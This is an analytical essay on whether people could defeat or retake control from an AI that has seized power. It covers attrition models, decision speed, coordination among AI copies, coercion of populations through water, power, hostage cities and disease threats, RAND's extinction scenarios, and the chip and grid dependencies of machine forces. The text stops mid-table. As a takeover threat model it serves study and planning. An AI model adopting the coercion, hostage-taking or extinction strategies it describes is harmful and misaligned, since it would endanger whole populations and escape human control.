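Guerrillas can reduce their losses by staying out of sight. Deitchman (1962), in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*, combined the two laws to show how such a force could beat regulars with better weapons and greater numbers. If people are the guerrillas, they aim at robots in the open, while the robots fire into places where people might be hiding. The robots' equation stays the same, but the people's becomes

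dH/dt = −aR × H/H₀

where H₀ is the number of fighters at the start. As the fighters become fewer, the robots hit them less often. Kress (2020), in *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare*, shows that the regular side then needs twice the effectiveness, or about 41 percent more units, to draw level. So 100,000 robots would need to be 200 times as effective as a million hidden fighters, instead of 100 times.

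Good surveillance would remove much of this advantage. In an extension of the model that Kress reviews, the regulars can see a fixed share of the guerrillas. If they see half, they need to be only 23 percent more effective than in an open battle, and if they see 80 percent, about 7 percent more effective.

Robot production also weakens the advantage of hiding. In Deitchman's equations, hiding reduces the number of fighters that people need against 100,000 robots from 200,000 to about 141,000 if the factories build no new robots. If they build 5,000 a day, the number falls only from 700,000 to about 690,000. Hiding keeps fighters alive, but they still have to destroy the new robots. Even if the robots could never hit them, people would need 500,000 fighters. Real guerrillas would probably need more, because people who spend most of their time hiding destroy fewer robots. They would do better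 to attack the factories and their supplies, which would reduce the production rate *p*.

Hidden fighters may also find recruits more easily. Kress describes a model in which the regulars' badly aimed fire kills civilians, and each civilian casualty leads some number of angry people to join the guerrillas. If each casualty produces one recruit, the regulars can't wipe out the guerrillas unless they have good information on more than half of their targets. The model treats the population as too large for the killing to reduce, so the result wouldn't apply to a controller prepared to kill everyone in an area.

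### Tests against real battles

The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) notes that theorists have developed many versions of the equations but done little to test them. One reason is that few armies have left daily records of both sides' strength and losses.

The best-known successful fit of the square law is J. H. Engel's 1954 study of the battle of Iwo Jima, where about 73,000 American troops landed over several days in 1945 and fought 21,500 entrenched Japanese. Stymfal repeated the work in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law* (2022) and found that the fitted curve explained 99 percent of the variation in American troop numbers. Engel's coefficients were 0.0544 for the Japanese and 0.0106 for the Americans, close to the robots' 0.04 and the soldiers' 0.01 in the example.

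The fit is weaker evidence for the model than it seems. No daily figures exist for Japanese losses, so Engel had to generate the Japanese curve from the model itself. Stymfal also found that the linear law explained 90 percent of the variation, and a logarithmic law, in which an army's losses depend only on its own size, explained 94 percent. Troop totals change gradually, so many smooth curves can fit them well. When Stymfal calculated *a* separately for each day, it varied widely and tended to fall as the battle went on.

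The tests with daily records of both sides went worse. According to Stymfal's review, *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign* (Bracken, 1995) found that the linear law best fitted that campaign, the Battle of the Bulge of 1944–45. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (Fricker, 1998) reanalysed it with air sorties included and concluded that neither law fits. In Fricker's best version, an army's losses rose with the cube of its own size and didn't depend on the enemy's numbers.

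*Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (Dinges, 2001) used 15 days of data on German and Soviet forces in the 1943 tank battle. The linear law fitted best, and all the models did considerably better when the data included only units that were actually fighting. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) found that neither the basic laws nor any version with constant coefficients fitted either battle particularly well. The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) says of the tests on both battles, "They failed." A study of the Inchon–Seoul campaign in the Korean War also rejected the square law, even when the coefficients could differ between phases.

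MacKay wasn't surprised that the equations fit the data poorly. The equations describe continuous slaughter with no tactics, and nobody collects good data in those conditions. The good data that exist probably describe many small engagements instead.

Lucas and Turkes also found that, with the right coefficients, the choice of law made little difference to how well the model described a past battle, but it matters a great deal when forecasting a war against robot factories. Under the square law, each soldier destroys the same number of robots per day however few are left, so a large enough army can win outright. Under the linear law for unaimed fire, robots become harder to find as the fleet shrinks, and the army loses a fixed number of soldiers for each robot it destroys. Suppose an army of a million faces 100,000 robots, with 5,000 more built each day. If it loses four soldiers for every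 robot, its advantage would be gone in 30 days. To hold out indefinitely, it would need 20,000 recruits a day, about 20 times as many as Russia recruits. If it lost only one soldier for every five robots, 1,000 recruits a day would be enough.

The threshold of 700,000 soldiers may therefore be too optimistic, since the square law fits badly in most battles analysts have tested. The exchange rate (soldiers lost per robot destroyed) is probably a safer guide than the number of soldiers people could raise.

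### A forecast for Ukraine

The historical tests all fit equations to battles whose results were already known. In 2023, Turchin published a model of the war in Ukraine before its outcome was known, and planned to test it properly after the war. In his model, an army does damage in proportion to the ammunition it uses, and each country's factories add to its ammunition stocks. Recruitment slows as the pool of potential soldiers runs out.

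Turchin wanted to compare two arguments with similar arithmetic and opposite conclusions. The economist Paul Krugman had argued that Ukraine's backers had 20 times Russia's economic output and could supply Ukraine until it won. The former intelligence officer Scott Ritter had argued that Ukraine was losing soldiers and equipment faster than it could replace them. With provisional data from summer 2023, Turchin's model favoured Russia, mainly because Russia was firing about 20,000 shells a day to Ukraine's 5,000.

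In May 2026, Turchin still called Ukraine's defeat inevitable unless something unforeseen happened, in *Is Ukraine-Russia War Entering the End Game?* Powell's model put the tipping point between July and September, although he commented under the article that it might come as late as January. In September, Ukraine was on the offensive near Lyman. The war isn't over, so Turchin could still be right, but Powell's original window has passed without a collapse.

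If analysts can't reliably forecast a war they have watched for years, they can't expect attrition equations to give precise results for one between people and an AI controller. The equations are more useful for showing which changes would most affect the outcome.

### Models of drone swarms

Recent work on drones replaces the constant coefficients with ones that depend on each machine's position. In *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026), attackers fly at a valuable target and defenders try to stop them. A drone's chance of destroying another falls smoothly with distance and also depends on how fast it can fire. The model uses these chances to calculate each drone's probability of survival over time. A defender can contribute only if it gets close enough in time, so the result depends on position and timing as well as numbers.

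*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulates two drone swarms colliding. The defenders fly straight at the middle of the attacking swarm, while the attackers try to steer around them. The program removes drones at random, and is more likely to remove those that face more danger.

Both models measure something closer to what people would need to retake control. They wouldn't have to destroy every robot if they could get enough force past the robots to capture or disable what the AI controller depends on. But both models are simulations with invented weapons, and neither includes a factory that supplies replacements. One-way attack drones would need another kind of equation, because they destroy themselves whether or not anyone shoots at them.

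### Terrain, supply and adaptation

Terrain can greatly change how large a force each side needs. Kress models attackers who must come through a narrow pass in single file, so that only the one in front can shoot, while all the defenders can. If every weapon is equally effective, 100 defenders can match 5,000 attackers. A controller guarding the few approaches to a factory could therefore manage with a much smaller force than the example suggests. Narrow approaches would also help people defend a mountain valley against ground robots, but much less against drones, which can fly over the ridge.

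In the basic equations, every soldier also has an endless supply of weapons. If the AI controller held most of the arms factories, additional recruits might add little fighting power while giving the robots more targets. Turchin's version includes stocks of ammunition, but not the difficulty of moving them to the front. H also includes only soldiers who fight. MacKay shows that if support units raise the effectiveness of fighting units in proportion to their numbers, the best army has half its people in support. An army with 700,000 fighters might then need 1.4 million people in total.

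Adaptation is the hardest thing to model. Turchin based his estimates on artillery, which caused over 80 percent of casualties in Ukraine before autumn 2023. After that, drones caused most of the deaths. He thinks this shift changed the course of the war less than people might think, but concedes that his model doesn't include it. In a war with an AI controller, both *a* and *b* would keep changing as each side learned from the other, and the controller would probably spread new tactics faster than people could.

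## Whether faster decisions and tighter coordination win wars

The Lanchester equations assume that each side fights at a steady rate, and leave out how quickly each side notices and responds to changes. An AI controller would probably have a large advantage in response speed, since software can read a sensor report and choose a response before an officer has finished reading the first line.

### Boyd's decision cycle

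The usual argument that speed wins wars comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who studied military history in retirement. He described combat as a loop of observing, orienting (making sense of what one has seen), deciding and acting, which officers call the OODA loop. In his 1987 briefing slides, published posthumously as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), he advised commanders to "operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries".

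Suppose one side needs 60 minutes to complete the cycle and the other needs 40. At one o'clock the slower side acts on what it saw at noon, but its enemy moved at 12:40 and is halfway through its next cycle. Boyd thought that after enough cycles the slower side's commanders could no longer keep an accurate picture of events, and would overreact to some things and ignore others. One of his examples was the American F-86 fighter in Korea, which gave pilots a better view than the Soviet-built MiG-15 and could switch between manoeuvres more quickly.

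In Boyd's theory, faster decisions work by confusing human opponents. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's slides, quotes him as insisting that people, not machines, fight wars. An AI controller could confuse human commanders this way. People could also mislead the AI, but they might gain less because a mistaken machine doesn't panic.

Hammond adds that Boyd's idea of rapidity included knowing when to slow down. Many Western officers learned a cruder version, in which the fastest fighter always wins. In *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat*, Canadian lieutenant-colonel Luft (2023) objects that many battles in history would have ended differently if this were true. Guerrillas often slow a war down on purpose because they can wait longer than the army hunting them.

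### The battlefield singularity

Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, found that some thinkers in China's People's Liberation Army expected machines to speed up combat until human cognition could no longer keep pace with decisions in battle. Kania thought China might be more willing than the United States to take people out of those decisions to gain an advantage.

The American version is often called hyperwar. In *Hyperwar*, an extract from a book on competition in AI, Scharre describes tactics changing until humans can't keep up. He told Science Focus that people would then "have to turn over the keys" to autonomous systems. In an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he argued that competition pushes armies towards this even if they don't want it.

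The same interview includes a case in which slowness helped, because a faster response could have started a nuclear war. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five and correctly concluded that it was a false alarm.

### AI pilots against human pilots

Air combat should favour speed more than almost any other kind of fighting. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight trials, a contest between AI programs flying simulated F-16s. The winning program, from Heron Systems, then beat an Air Force F-16 instructor in five straight dogfights. Scharre, who remembered the score as 15 to zero, said the program made split-second gunshots that people can't make. However, Aviation Today (2020) reported that the program had perfect information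 about both aircraft, which no pilot has in a real fight.

DARPA and the Air Force moved to real aircraft in September 2023. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reported that an AI flew a modified F-16, with a safety pilot on board, against a crewed F-16. Officials said the AI "performed well in general" but kept its win-loss record secret. According to Aerospace America, AI pilots on that aircraft still had "perfect" information and worked with simulations instead of live sensors.

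A Swedish trial in 2025 came closer to combat conditions. The aircraft maker Saab let Centaur, an AI pilot from the German company Helsing, fly an operational Gripen E using the jet's own sensors. On the third flight it faced a crewed Gripen D at distances beyond visual range. Centaur manoeuvred by itself and told the human pilot when to fire simulated weapons, according to The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*. The trial didn't settle whether the AI or the human pilot was better. Saab's innovation chief, Marcus Wandt, said it was "not a given who will win", according to Gandhi, in *AI takes over Gripen E fighter jet in dogfight trial*. He expected human pilots to quickly lose any chance of winning, though his company sells the aircraft.

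In July 2026 DARPA began flying AI on F-16s with the same sensors and incomplete information as human pilots. DARPA plans to start with dogfights, add electronic warfare, and work up to four aircraft against four. The flights should eventually show how AI copes with uncertainty and deception. When they began, DARPA said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in the confusion of real war.

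### More targets, but not necessarily more victories

AI has a clearer lead in planning. In the summer of 2025 the US Air Force ran an experiment called DASH-2, in which people and software matched weapons to targets. The software took about eight seconds to produce 10 plans, while human operators took 16 minutes to produce three, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Some of the software's plans wouldn't have worked; a typical mistake was choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor on a cloudy day. The U.S. Department of War reported that two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, of which a commander can use only one.

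DASH-3, held that autumn, also compared the quality of the plans. The best of six AI tools produced viable plans 97 percent of the time. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) describes conditions that favoured the AI. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, and one participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The winning company also reworked all the briefing material so that its software could read it.

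The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested such tools on a much larger scale. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that merges intelligence from many sources and suggests targets. Anthropic's Claude worked inside it as an additional reasoning layer. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said AI had cut processes from hours or days to seconds. Another commander said threat warnings now reached cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

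After the first day, the average fell to about 320 targets a day, a third of the opening rate. Planners had presumably prepared much of the first day's list before the war, and aircraft and munitions probably limited the pace after that. By August the United States had used nearly all its long-range missiles, according to CBS News' *U.S. has used nearly all its stockpile of long-range missiles*.

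Cooper said the campaign met its military objectives in under 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten its region, but later reports make that hard to accept in full. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, wrote in late November that Iran was still striking American forces and effectively blockading the Strait of Hormuz. Cooper had reportedly told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted. *Iran still holds half of pre-war missile arsenal* (i24NEWS, 2026) reported in mid-November that American officials estimated Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles left and was rebuilding its stock.

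Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. That seems right, although nobody knows how the war would have gone without AI, and faster warnings may well have saved crews. The comparison with an AI controller is also imperfect. The United States was trying to change a government's behaviour mainly by bombing, and its voters were tiring of the war, whereas an AI controller would have no voters and might have ground robots to send in after the strikes.

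Fast targeting also spreads old mistakes faster. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor cites reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. An AI controller might not care about such deaths, but strikes on the wrong places would still waste munitions and could drive survivors into the resistance.

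### How much time instant decisions save

Faster thinking can save only the time that a force spends thinking. If a cycle takes T minutes and D of those go on deciding, a side that decides instantly completes it

T ÷ (T − D)

times as fast. A 60-minute cycle with 20 minutes of deciding shrinks to 40 minutes, so instant decisions make it at most 1.5 times as fast. If deciding takes 50 of the 60 minutes, the cycle shrinks to 10 minutes and becomes six times as fast.

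The AI tools in DASH-3 did one of the 13 steps the Air Force takes to make an executable plan. If all 13 took equally long, doing that one instantly would cut planning time by only about 8 percent. Even if software did every step, the aircraft would still need time to fly to the target.

The table applies the formula to four kinds of operation. The times are invented, but the rows would probably stay in the same order with more accurate ones.

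| Operation | Full cycle | Time spent deciding | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence, one shot | 60 seconds | 50 seconds | 6 times |
| Ground assault | 6 hours | 1 hour | 1.2 times |
| Siege | 60 days | 2 days | 1.03 times |
| Doubling factory output | 12 months | 1.5 months | 1.14 times |

A drone flying at 180 km/h covers its last 12 kilometres in four minutes. On the table's figures, a human crew would get four shots at it in that time and a machine would get 24, if it had enough ammunition. Speed helps most in a case like this, but people could match much of the machine's advantage with automatic weapons. Since about 1980, navies have had guns that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a person to approve each shot.

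A ground assault can move only as fast as its vehicles. Faster planning would not have made the 28 Ukrainian robots near Lyman drive any faster, though faster rerouting might have saved some of them from Russian drones. Faster decisions matter more during the fighting itself, because a drone has only seconds to hit a soldier before he reaches cover.

In a siege, both sides mostly wait for food, fuel or ammunition to run out, so an AI controller besieging a town would gain almost nothing from thinking faster. Needing no food and not getting bored would help it more.

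The small gain in factory-building speed compounds. If output doubles every year, it grows 32-fold in five years. If each doubling is 1.14 times as fast, output grows about 52-fold, so the faster side ends with over 60 percent more production. That could affect a long war more than a sixfold advantage in shooting down drones.

Completing the cycle faster also doesn't raise fighting strength by the same factor. In the earlier Lanchester example, people needed 700,000 soldiers to defeat 100,000 robots backed by factories making 5,000 a day. They would need about 745,000 if each robot put soldiers out of action 1.5 times as fast, and about 990,000 if it did so six times as fast. Halving robot production would lower the number needed by almost as much as the sixfold increase in speed would raise it.

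### Many copies with one plan

An AI controller may gain more from coordination than from quick reactions. Human armed forces lose a lot of time coordinating between organisations. The US Air Force general responsible for command networks said he was trying to combine separate "stovepipes", each with its own tools. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon project to link the networks of all the services and allies. In 2025 the US government's auditors recommended that the Pentagon find a way to share lessons learned in that project.

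Copies of one AI model would have no careers or service budgets to protect, and they could all work from the same plan. A copy that discovered how to avoid a new type of jammer could send the others a short written instruction in a fraction of a second. A 10-gigabyte software update would take more than two hours over a 10-megabit-per-second link, and if the fix required a new antenna, someone would have to fit one to every drone.

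Copies of the same model can still disagree, however. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that staying in control takes a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and that the parts of a system must have compatible goals. They note that the loop can fail when actions are mistimed. Two copies with the same ultimate aim might both demand the same electricity, one for a battery plant and the other for air defence. A central planner could settle that in moments if it could communicate with both.

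Jamming or damaged cables would often stop copies of the AI from communicating. Each copy could partly make up for this by working out what another would do with the same information. Boyd wanted something similar from human armies, whose subordinates would understand the commander's intention well enough to act without orders. But a copy that has seen an ambush will reach different conclusions from one that hasn't. The longer the links stay down, the more the copies' plans diverge, and the AI begins to have the same coordination problems as an ordinary army.

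Deception could exploit the controller's speed, because a system that fires within seconds of seeing a target has little time to recognize a decoy. Copies of the AI with the same habits will also tend to fall for the same trick until one of them notices. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that AI often performs much worse outside the conditions of its training, as when a model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Human-level AI should cope better with unfamiliar conditions than today's targeting software, and could learn to suspect a trick as a good officer does, but checking its suspicions would take time and reduce its speed advantage.

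If the controller consisted of several different AI systems, they could also become rivals. Systems from different developers might want different things after victory, and each would have reason to hide its reserves from the others. They could bargain much faster than human allies do and still fail to agree. The advantages of copying therefore apply fully only when one model, or one clearly dominant system, is in charge.

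### People with AI tools of their own

People might close much of the gap with AI tools they could trust. In the 60-minute cycle with 50 minutes of deciding, a controller that decides instantly finishes in 10 minutes, six times as fast as people. If a tool drafted a plan in one minute and an officer spent five minutes checking it, people would finish in 16 minutes, and the controller would be 1.6 times as fast. If deciding originally took 20 of the 60 minutes, the same tool would reduce the controller's advantage from 1.5 times as fast to 1.15 times.

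Weaker sides already try to use AI tools. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reported that an Iran-linked user had tried to target American naval forces with Claude. Anthropic, which runs Claude, disclosed the attempt. Whoever runs the servers can watch what users ask and cut them off, so people fighting an AI controller would need models on hardware it couldn't reach, with enough electricity to run them and current information from the front.

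People would also need good reason to believe that the controller had not corrupted their tools. A planning assistant that secretly worked for the enemy would be worse than a slow human staff. People could compare answers from models by different developers, or keep old copies from before the takeover, but both precautions work best if prepared in advance.

Soldiers might distrust even a tool that works. In one DARPA test, a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. Air defence would require far more trust, since a drone four minutes away would arrive before officers could finish a five-minute check. They would have to approve the rules beforehand and let software fire by itself, which they might distrust because the war began when armed AI stopped obeying orders.

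## How a human population can be attacked or coerced

An AI controller would not have to beat a human army if it could starve the society that supplies the army. People survive only a few days without water and a few weeks without food. They also need warmth in winter, and some die without daily medicine such as insulin. A data centre stops even sooner without power, but it can restart when the power returns.

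People also take about two decades to replace, counting from birth to fighting age. Even if robot production doubled only every two years, it would grow a thousandfold in that time.

FAO (2026), the United Nations' food agency, forecast in November that world cereal stocks would equal 32.4 percent of a year's use, or about four months. Livestock and industry use much of that grain, so if people ate all of it, the stocks would provide enough calories for roughly six months, provided that trains and trucks still delivered it. New harvests need fertiliser and fuel. FAO reported in December that high prices for both were already weighing on planting decisions in several major producing countries. A controller that ran the fertiliser plants and refineries could withhold supplies altogether, which would hurt harvests far more than high prices do.

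### Coercion without fighting

If people had already automated their farms, grids and water works, the controller could switch them off. The effect would vary by place. More than 60 million people around the Persian Gulf rely to some extent on desalination plants, which turn seawater into drinking water, the historian Chris Low said in Scientific American's *War in Iran spotlights the risk to drinking water*. Low thought that Qatar, Bahrain and Kuwait had enough water in reserve for a few days to a week. A leaked American cable from 2008 warned that Riyadh, the Saudi capital, "would have to evacuate within a week" if it lost its main supply, according to Fortune (2026), though Saudi Arabia has since built reservoirs and extra pipelines. Losing desalination would hardly affect Iranians, because it meets only 3 percent of Iran's water needs.

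A population that loses its water supply can also get help from outside. After Iraqi forces wrecked Kuwait's water plants in 1991, restoring the supply took weeks or months. Meanwhile, tankers brought water from Saudi Arabia, and bottled water came from as far away as Turkey. An AI that also ran the neighbours' ports and trucks could prevent such help.

Switching off a power station gives the controller more leverage than bombing it, because the controller can offer to switch it back on. The controller can also choose whom to punish. If all money were electronic, it could block a striker's card while leaving the neighbours' cards working, and it could make an automated hospital turn away the families of known fighters. Cash, wells, wood stoves and doctors who can work without the hospital's software would weaken these threats.

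### How Ukrainians have responded to blackouts

Russia has tried a cruder method, bombing Ukraine's energy system. DW reported that early in 2026 many Ukrainians went 20 hours or more a day without water or electricity, and at times without heat, at −15 °C. In a poll reported by the Kyiv Independent, about 88 percent of Ukrainians said they thought Russia was attacking the energy system to make them surrender.

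The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology regularly asks Ukrainians how long they are ready to endure the war. The table combines results reported in *Every second Ukrainian is ready to endure the war* (UNN, 2026), *Ukrainians' willingness to endure the war rebounds to 61%, KIIS poll finds* (Aris, 2026), and *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace* (Grushetskyi, 2026).

| Survey in 2026 | Ready to endure "as long as necessary" |
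|---|---|
| Late January | 65% |
| Mid-February | 52% |
| Early March | 54% |
| April | 48% |
| Late July to early August | 61% |
| October | 62–63% |
| Late November to early December | 55% |

Willingness to endure fell sharply during the winter, recovered by summer and fell again as the cold returned. The cold was not the only cause. Aris mentions a riot against conscription in the spring, and Grushetskyi lists attacks on civilians and political events among possible reasons for the latest fall. According to Re: Russia, 72 percent of people in Kyiv were willing to endure in January, which was above the national average even though the energy crisis there was severe. So hardship seems to wear people down, but not in simple proportion to how much they suffer.

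In October the institute asked more directly about a winter in which Russia tried to leave people without light, heat and sewage. Radio Svoboda reported that 76 percent would support continued resistance, while 15 percent would accept any Russian demands, even ones that looked like capitulation. The institute interviewed 828 adults by phone in government-held territory (Grushetskyi 2026, *Russian strikes on Ukraine, Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil refineries*). It did not reach people who had fled abroad, so the poll may somewhat overstate how steadfast Ukrainians would be if everyone had stayed.

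This is good evidence that people don't surrender as soon as they lose electricity. But Ukrainians have a government, an army and allies who send equipment, and people under an AI controller might have none of these. The controller could also reward individual households for giving in, which Russia can't easily do, and it might get enough workers from the 15 percent without persuading anyone else.

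### Hostage cities

People would also be less willing to counterattack if they relied on the same systems as the controller. If the same power lines supply a data centre and a hospital, people can't cut them without hurting patients. The controller could also make explicit threats. Suppose people plan an attack with a 60 percent chance of success, and the controller will cut off a city of 5 million if the attack fails. Even if only a tenth of the inhabitants died, commanders would have to accept a 40 percent chance of causing 500,000 deaths. Many would hesitate, and some would have families in the city.

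The controller would also have reasons to hesitate before destroying a city. It could no longer use that city as a hostage, the survivors would have less to lose by fighting, and the controller would lose workers. An AI that still needed human labour could sacrifice one city and draw on the others, so a threat to one city would be credible long before a threat to everyone. The loss of workers would not restrain a self-sufficient AI.

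People couldn't respond in kind to a threat of disease, because disease doesn't infect machines. Shulman mentioned such a threat as a way to deter governments from bombing data centres. An outbreak could stop an offensive without killing many people, since armies and arms factories bring people close together. In 2020 an outbreak of COVID-19 kept the American aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt at Guam for nearly two months, though only one sailor died. But an epidemic would also reach the people working for the controller, and could easily spread beyond the region the controller meant to threaten.

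### RAND's study of extinction

A controller might also try to kill everyone. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines whether AI could do this. Michael Vermeer, who led this work and the RAND paper on hijacked robots, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

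Vermeer and his colleagues looked at three ways AI might cause human extinction, starting with nuclear war. Vermeer wrote that even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive, because humans are so numerous and scattered.

The second was disease, which the team found harder to dismiss. Vermeer pointed out how many people even an extremely deadly pathogen would leave alive. With a world population of about 8.2 billion and a death rate of 99.99 percent,

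8,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 820,000 survivors.

To cause extinction, the AI would also have to find and kill communities that had isolated themselves, because a few thousand survivors could eventually repopulate. The RAND team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but did not rule it out, according to passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

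The third route was geoengineering, or deliberately changing the climate. Ordinary global warming would leave some habitable places, even if only near the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. Vermeer wrote that a few hundred million tonnes of them could leave nowhere for people to live. The team called this "a true extinction threat" that might refute its hypothesis, although it was unsure what AI would contribute.

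Vermeer's summary that people are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" was the hypothesis, and the results support it only partly. The team did show that extinction would be hard to bring about and would not happen by accident. An AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
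- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. The last is close to self-sufficiency, so a human-level AI that still relied on miners and electricians would destroy itself by killing them all. The team also warned that an attacker might combine several methods, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

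### Losing control without dying out

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, replied that people would lose control long before they died out. Conquerors rarely kill all their subjects. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.013 percent of the country's 9 million inhabitants. An AI that had won control could kill people later, by any method and over any length of time.

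The reply is right about control, though RAND chose to study only extinction. The Rotterdam figure is a poor guide to how many deaths make a country surrender, because the Dutch army was already losing and Germany had threatened to bomb Utrecht next. Ukraine has lost a far larger share of its people and is still fighting. The Dutch also regained their freedom five years later, when Allied armies arrived from outside, which could not happen if an AI controller ruled everywhere.

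Humanity could survive without being able to retake control. Survival requires a few thousand people somewhere to stay alive and raise children, but to retake control, people need an organised force that can reach the AI's factories and data centres and win there. Public forecasts often blur this distinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation.

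### What helps people survive

People are well suited to surviving. Cuts and many broken bones heal without spare parts. A human body runs on about 120 watts, which it can get from crops such as potatoes, and people can farm, build and fight without electronics. Luisa Rodriguez, the podcast host who interviewed Scharre, had earlier studied whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction. She estimated that between 1 and 2 billion people are subsistence farmers, most of whom know how to grow their own food.

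To show how much local knowledge matters, Rodriguez gives the example of the Franklin expedition, whose more than 100 explorers died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had hunted for millennia. Resistance fighters who know the wells, paths and families of their own district would have a similar advantage, but would lose much of it if the controller drove them out.

Dispersal helps because separate groups rarely fail for the same reason. Using Rodriguez's method, suppose 800,000 survivors live in 80 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 90 percent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is

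0.9⁸⁰ ≈ 0.0002, or about 1 in 4,600.

Rodriguez was considering dangers such as drought, which may ruin one group and spare the next. An AI controller that hunted survivors would threaten all the groups at once, so their fates would not be independent and the chance of extinction could be much higher than she estimated. Even without such an AI, she thought extinction would become more likely than not once the number of survivors fell to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

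### How many survivors could mount an offensive

Scattered groups are hard to exterminate, but they lose most of their advantage in numbers if they attack separately. In the earlier attrition example, even a united army needed 700,000 soldiers to win. Ukraine's effective force was about 1.25 percent of its population. At that rate, an army of 700,000 would require a population of 56 million.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors, from 8 billion | Soldiers at Ukraine's rate |
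|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | 50 million |
| 90% | 800 million | 10 million |
| 99% | 80 million | 1 million |
| 99.9% | 8 million | 100,000 |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | 10,000 |

If humanity lost 99 percent of its people, there would be enough survivors to raise an army like Ukraine's, but they would not be one country with Ukraine's factories and foreign suppliers. Subsistence farmers can't make motors, batteries or explosives in the quantities that Ukraine's army uses, and they can't easily feed an army that is away from its fields.

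Losing industry would also reduce the number of survivors. Rodriguez considered a catastrophe that killed half of humanity and was followed by a worldwide collapse of industrial food, water and power. She expected several tens of millions of the 4 billion initial survivors to survive indefinitely, but she doubted that such a complete collapse would happen with so many people left to prevent it. If it did, there would be about as many survivors as the 56 million people in the example, spread across every continent and with almost no modern weapons. A single country of 60 million with working power stations and electronics plants would be a more serious opponent for the controller.

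Survivors could try to rebuild first, but population growth is slow. A population of 800,000 growing by 2.5 percent a year would double every 28 years and take about 170 years to reach 56 million. In that time, a robot fleet that doubled only once a decade would grow more than 100,000-fold.

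## How machine forces can be broken by strikes, sabotage and shared faults

People who can't outgrow a robot fleet might still stop it by attacking what it depends on. In the earlier attrition example, halving robot production helped people far more than destroying half the existing fleet. Factories are also easier to find than guerrillas. The effect of attacking them depends mostly on how quickly the AI can repair the damage.

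### What the machines run on

An AI-run force depends on data centres, electric power, chip plants, motors and communications. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large AI computing clusters found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power and China had 15 percent, though the survey covered only a minority of the world's clusters. Taiwan made roughly nine-tenths of the most advanced chips in the early 2020s, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines that print their finest patterns. The International Energy Agency put China's share of sintered permanent magnets, the strong kind in most drone and robot motors, at 94 percent in 2024.

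Power stations are far more scattered, but the large transformers that connect them to the grid are hard to replace. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found in 2025 that buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for one. Sofi (2026), in *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout*, notes that President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act for grid equipment in April.

Communications networks have the most spare routes. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) counts more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and over 1,000 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another.

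| Part of the base | Concentration | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|
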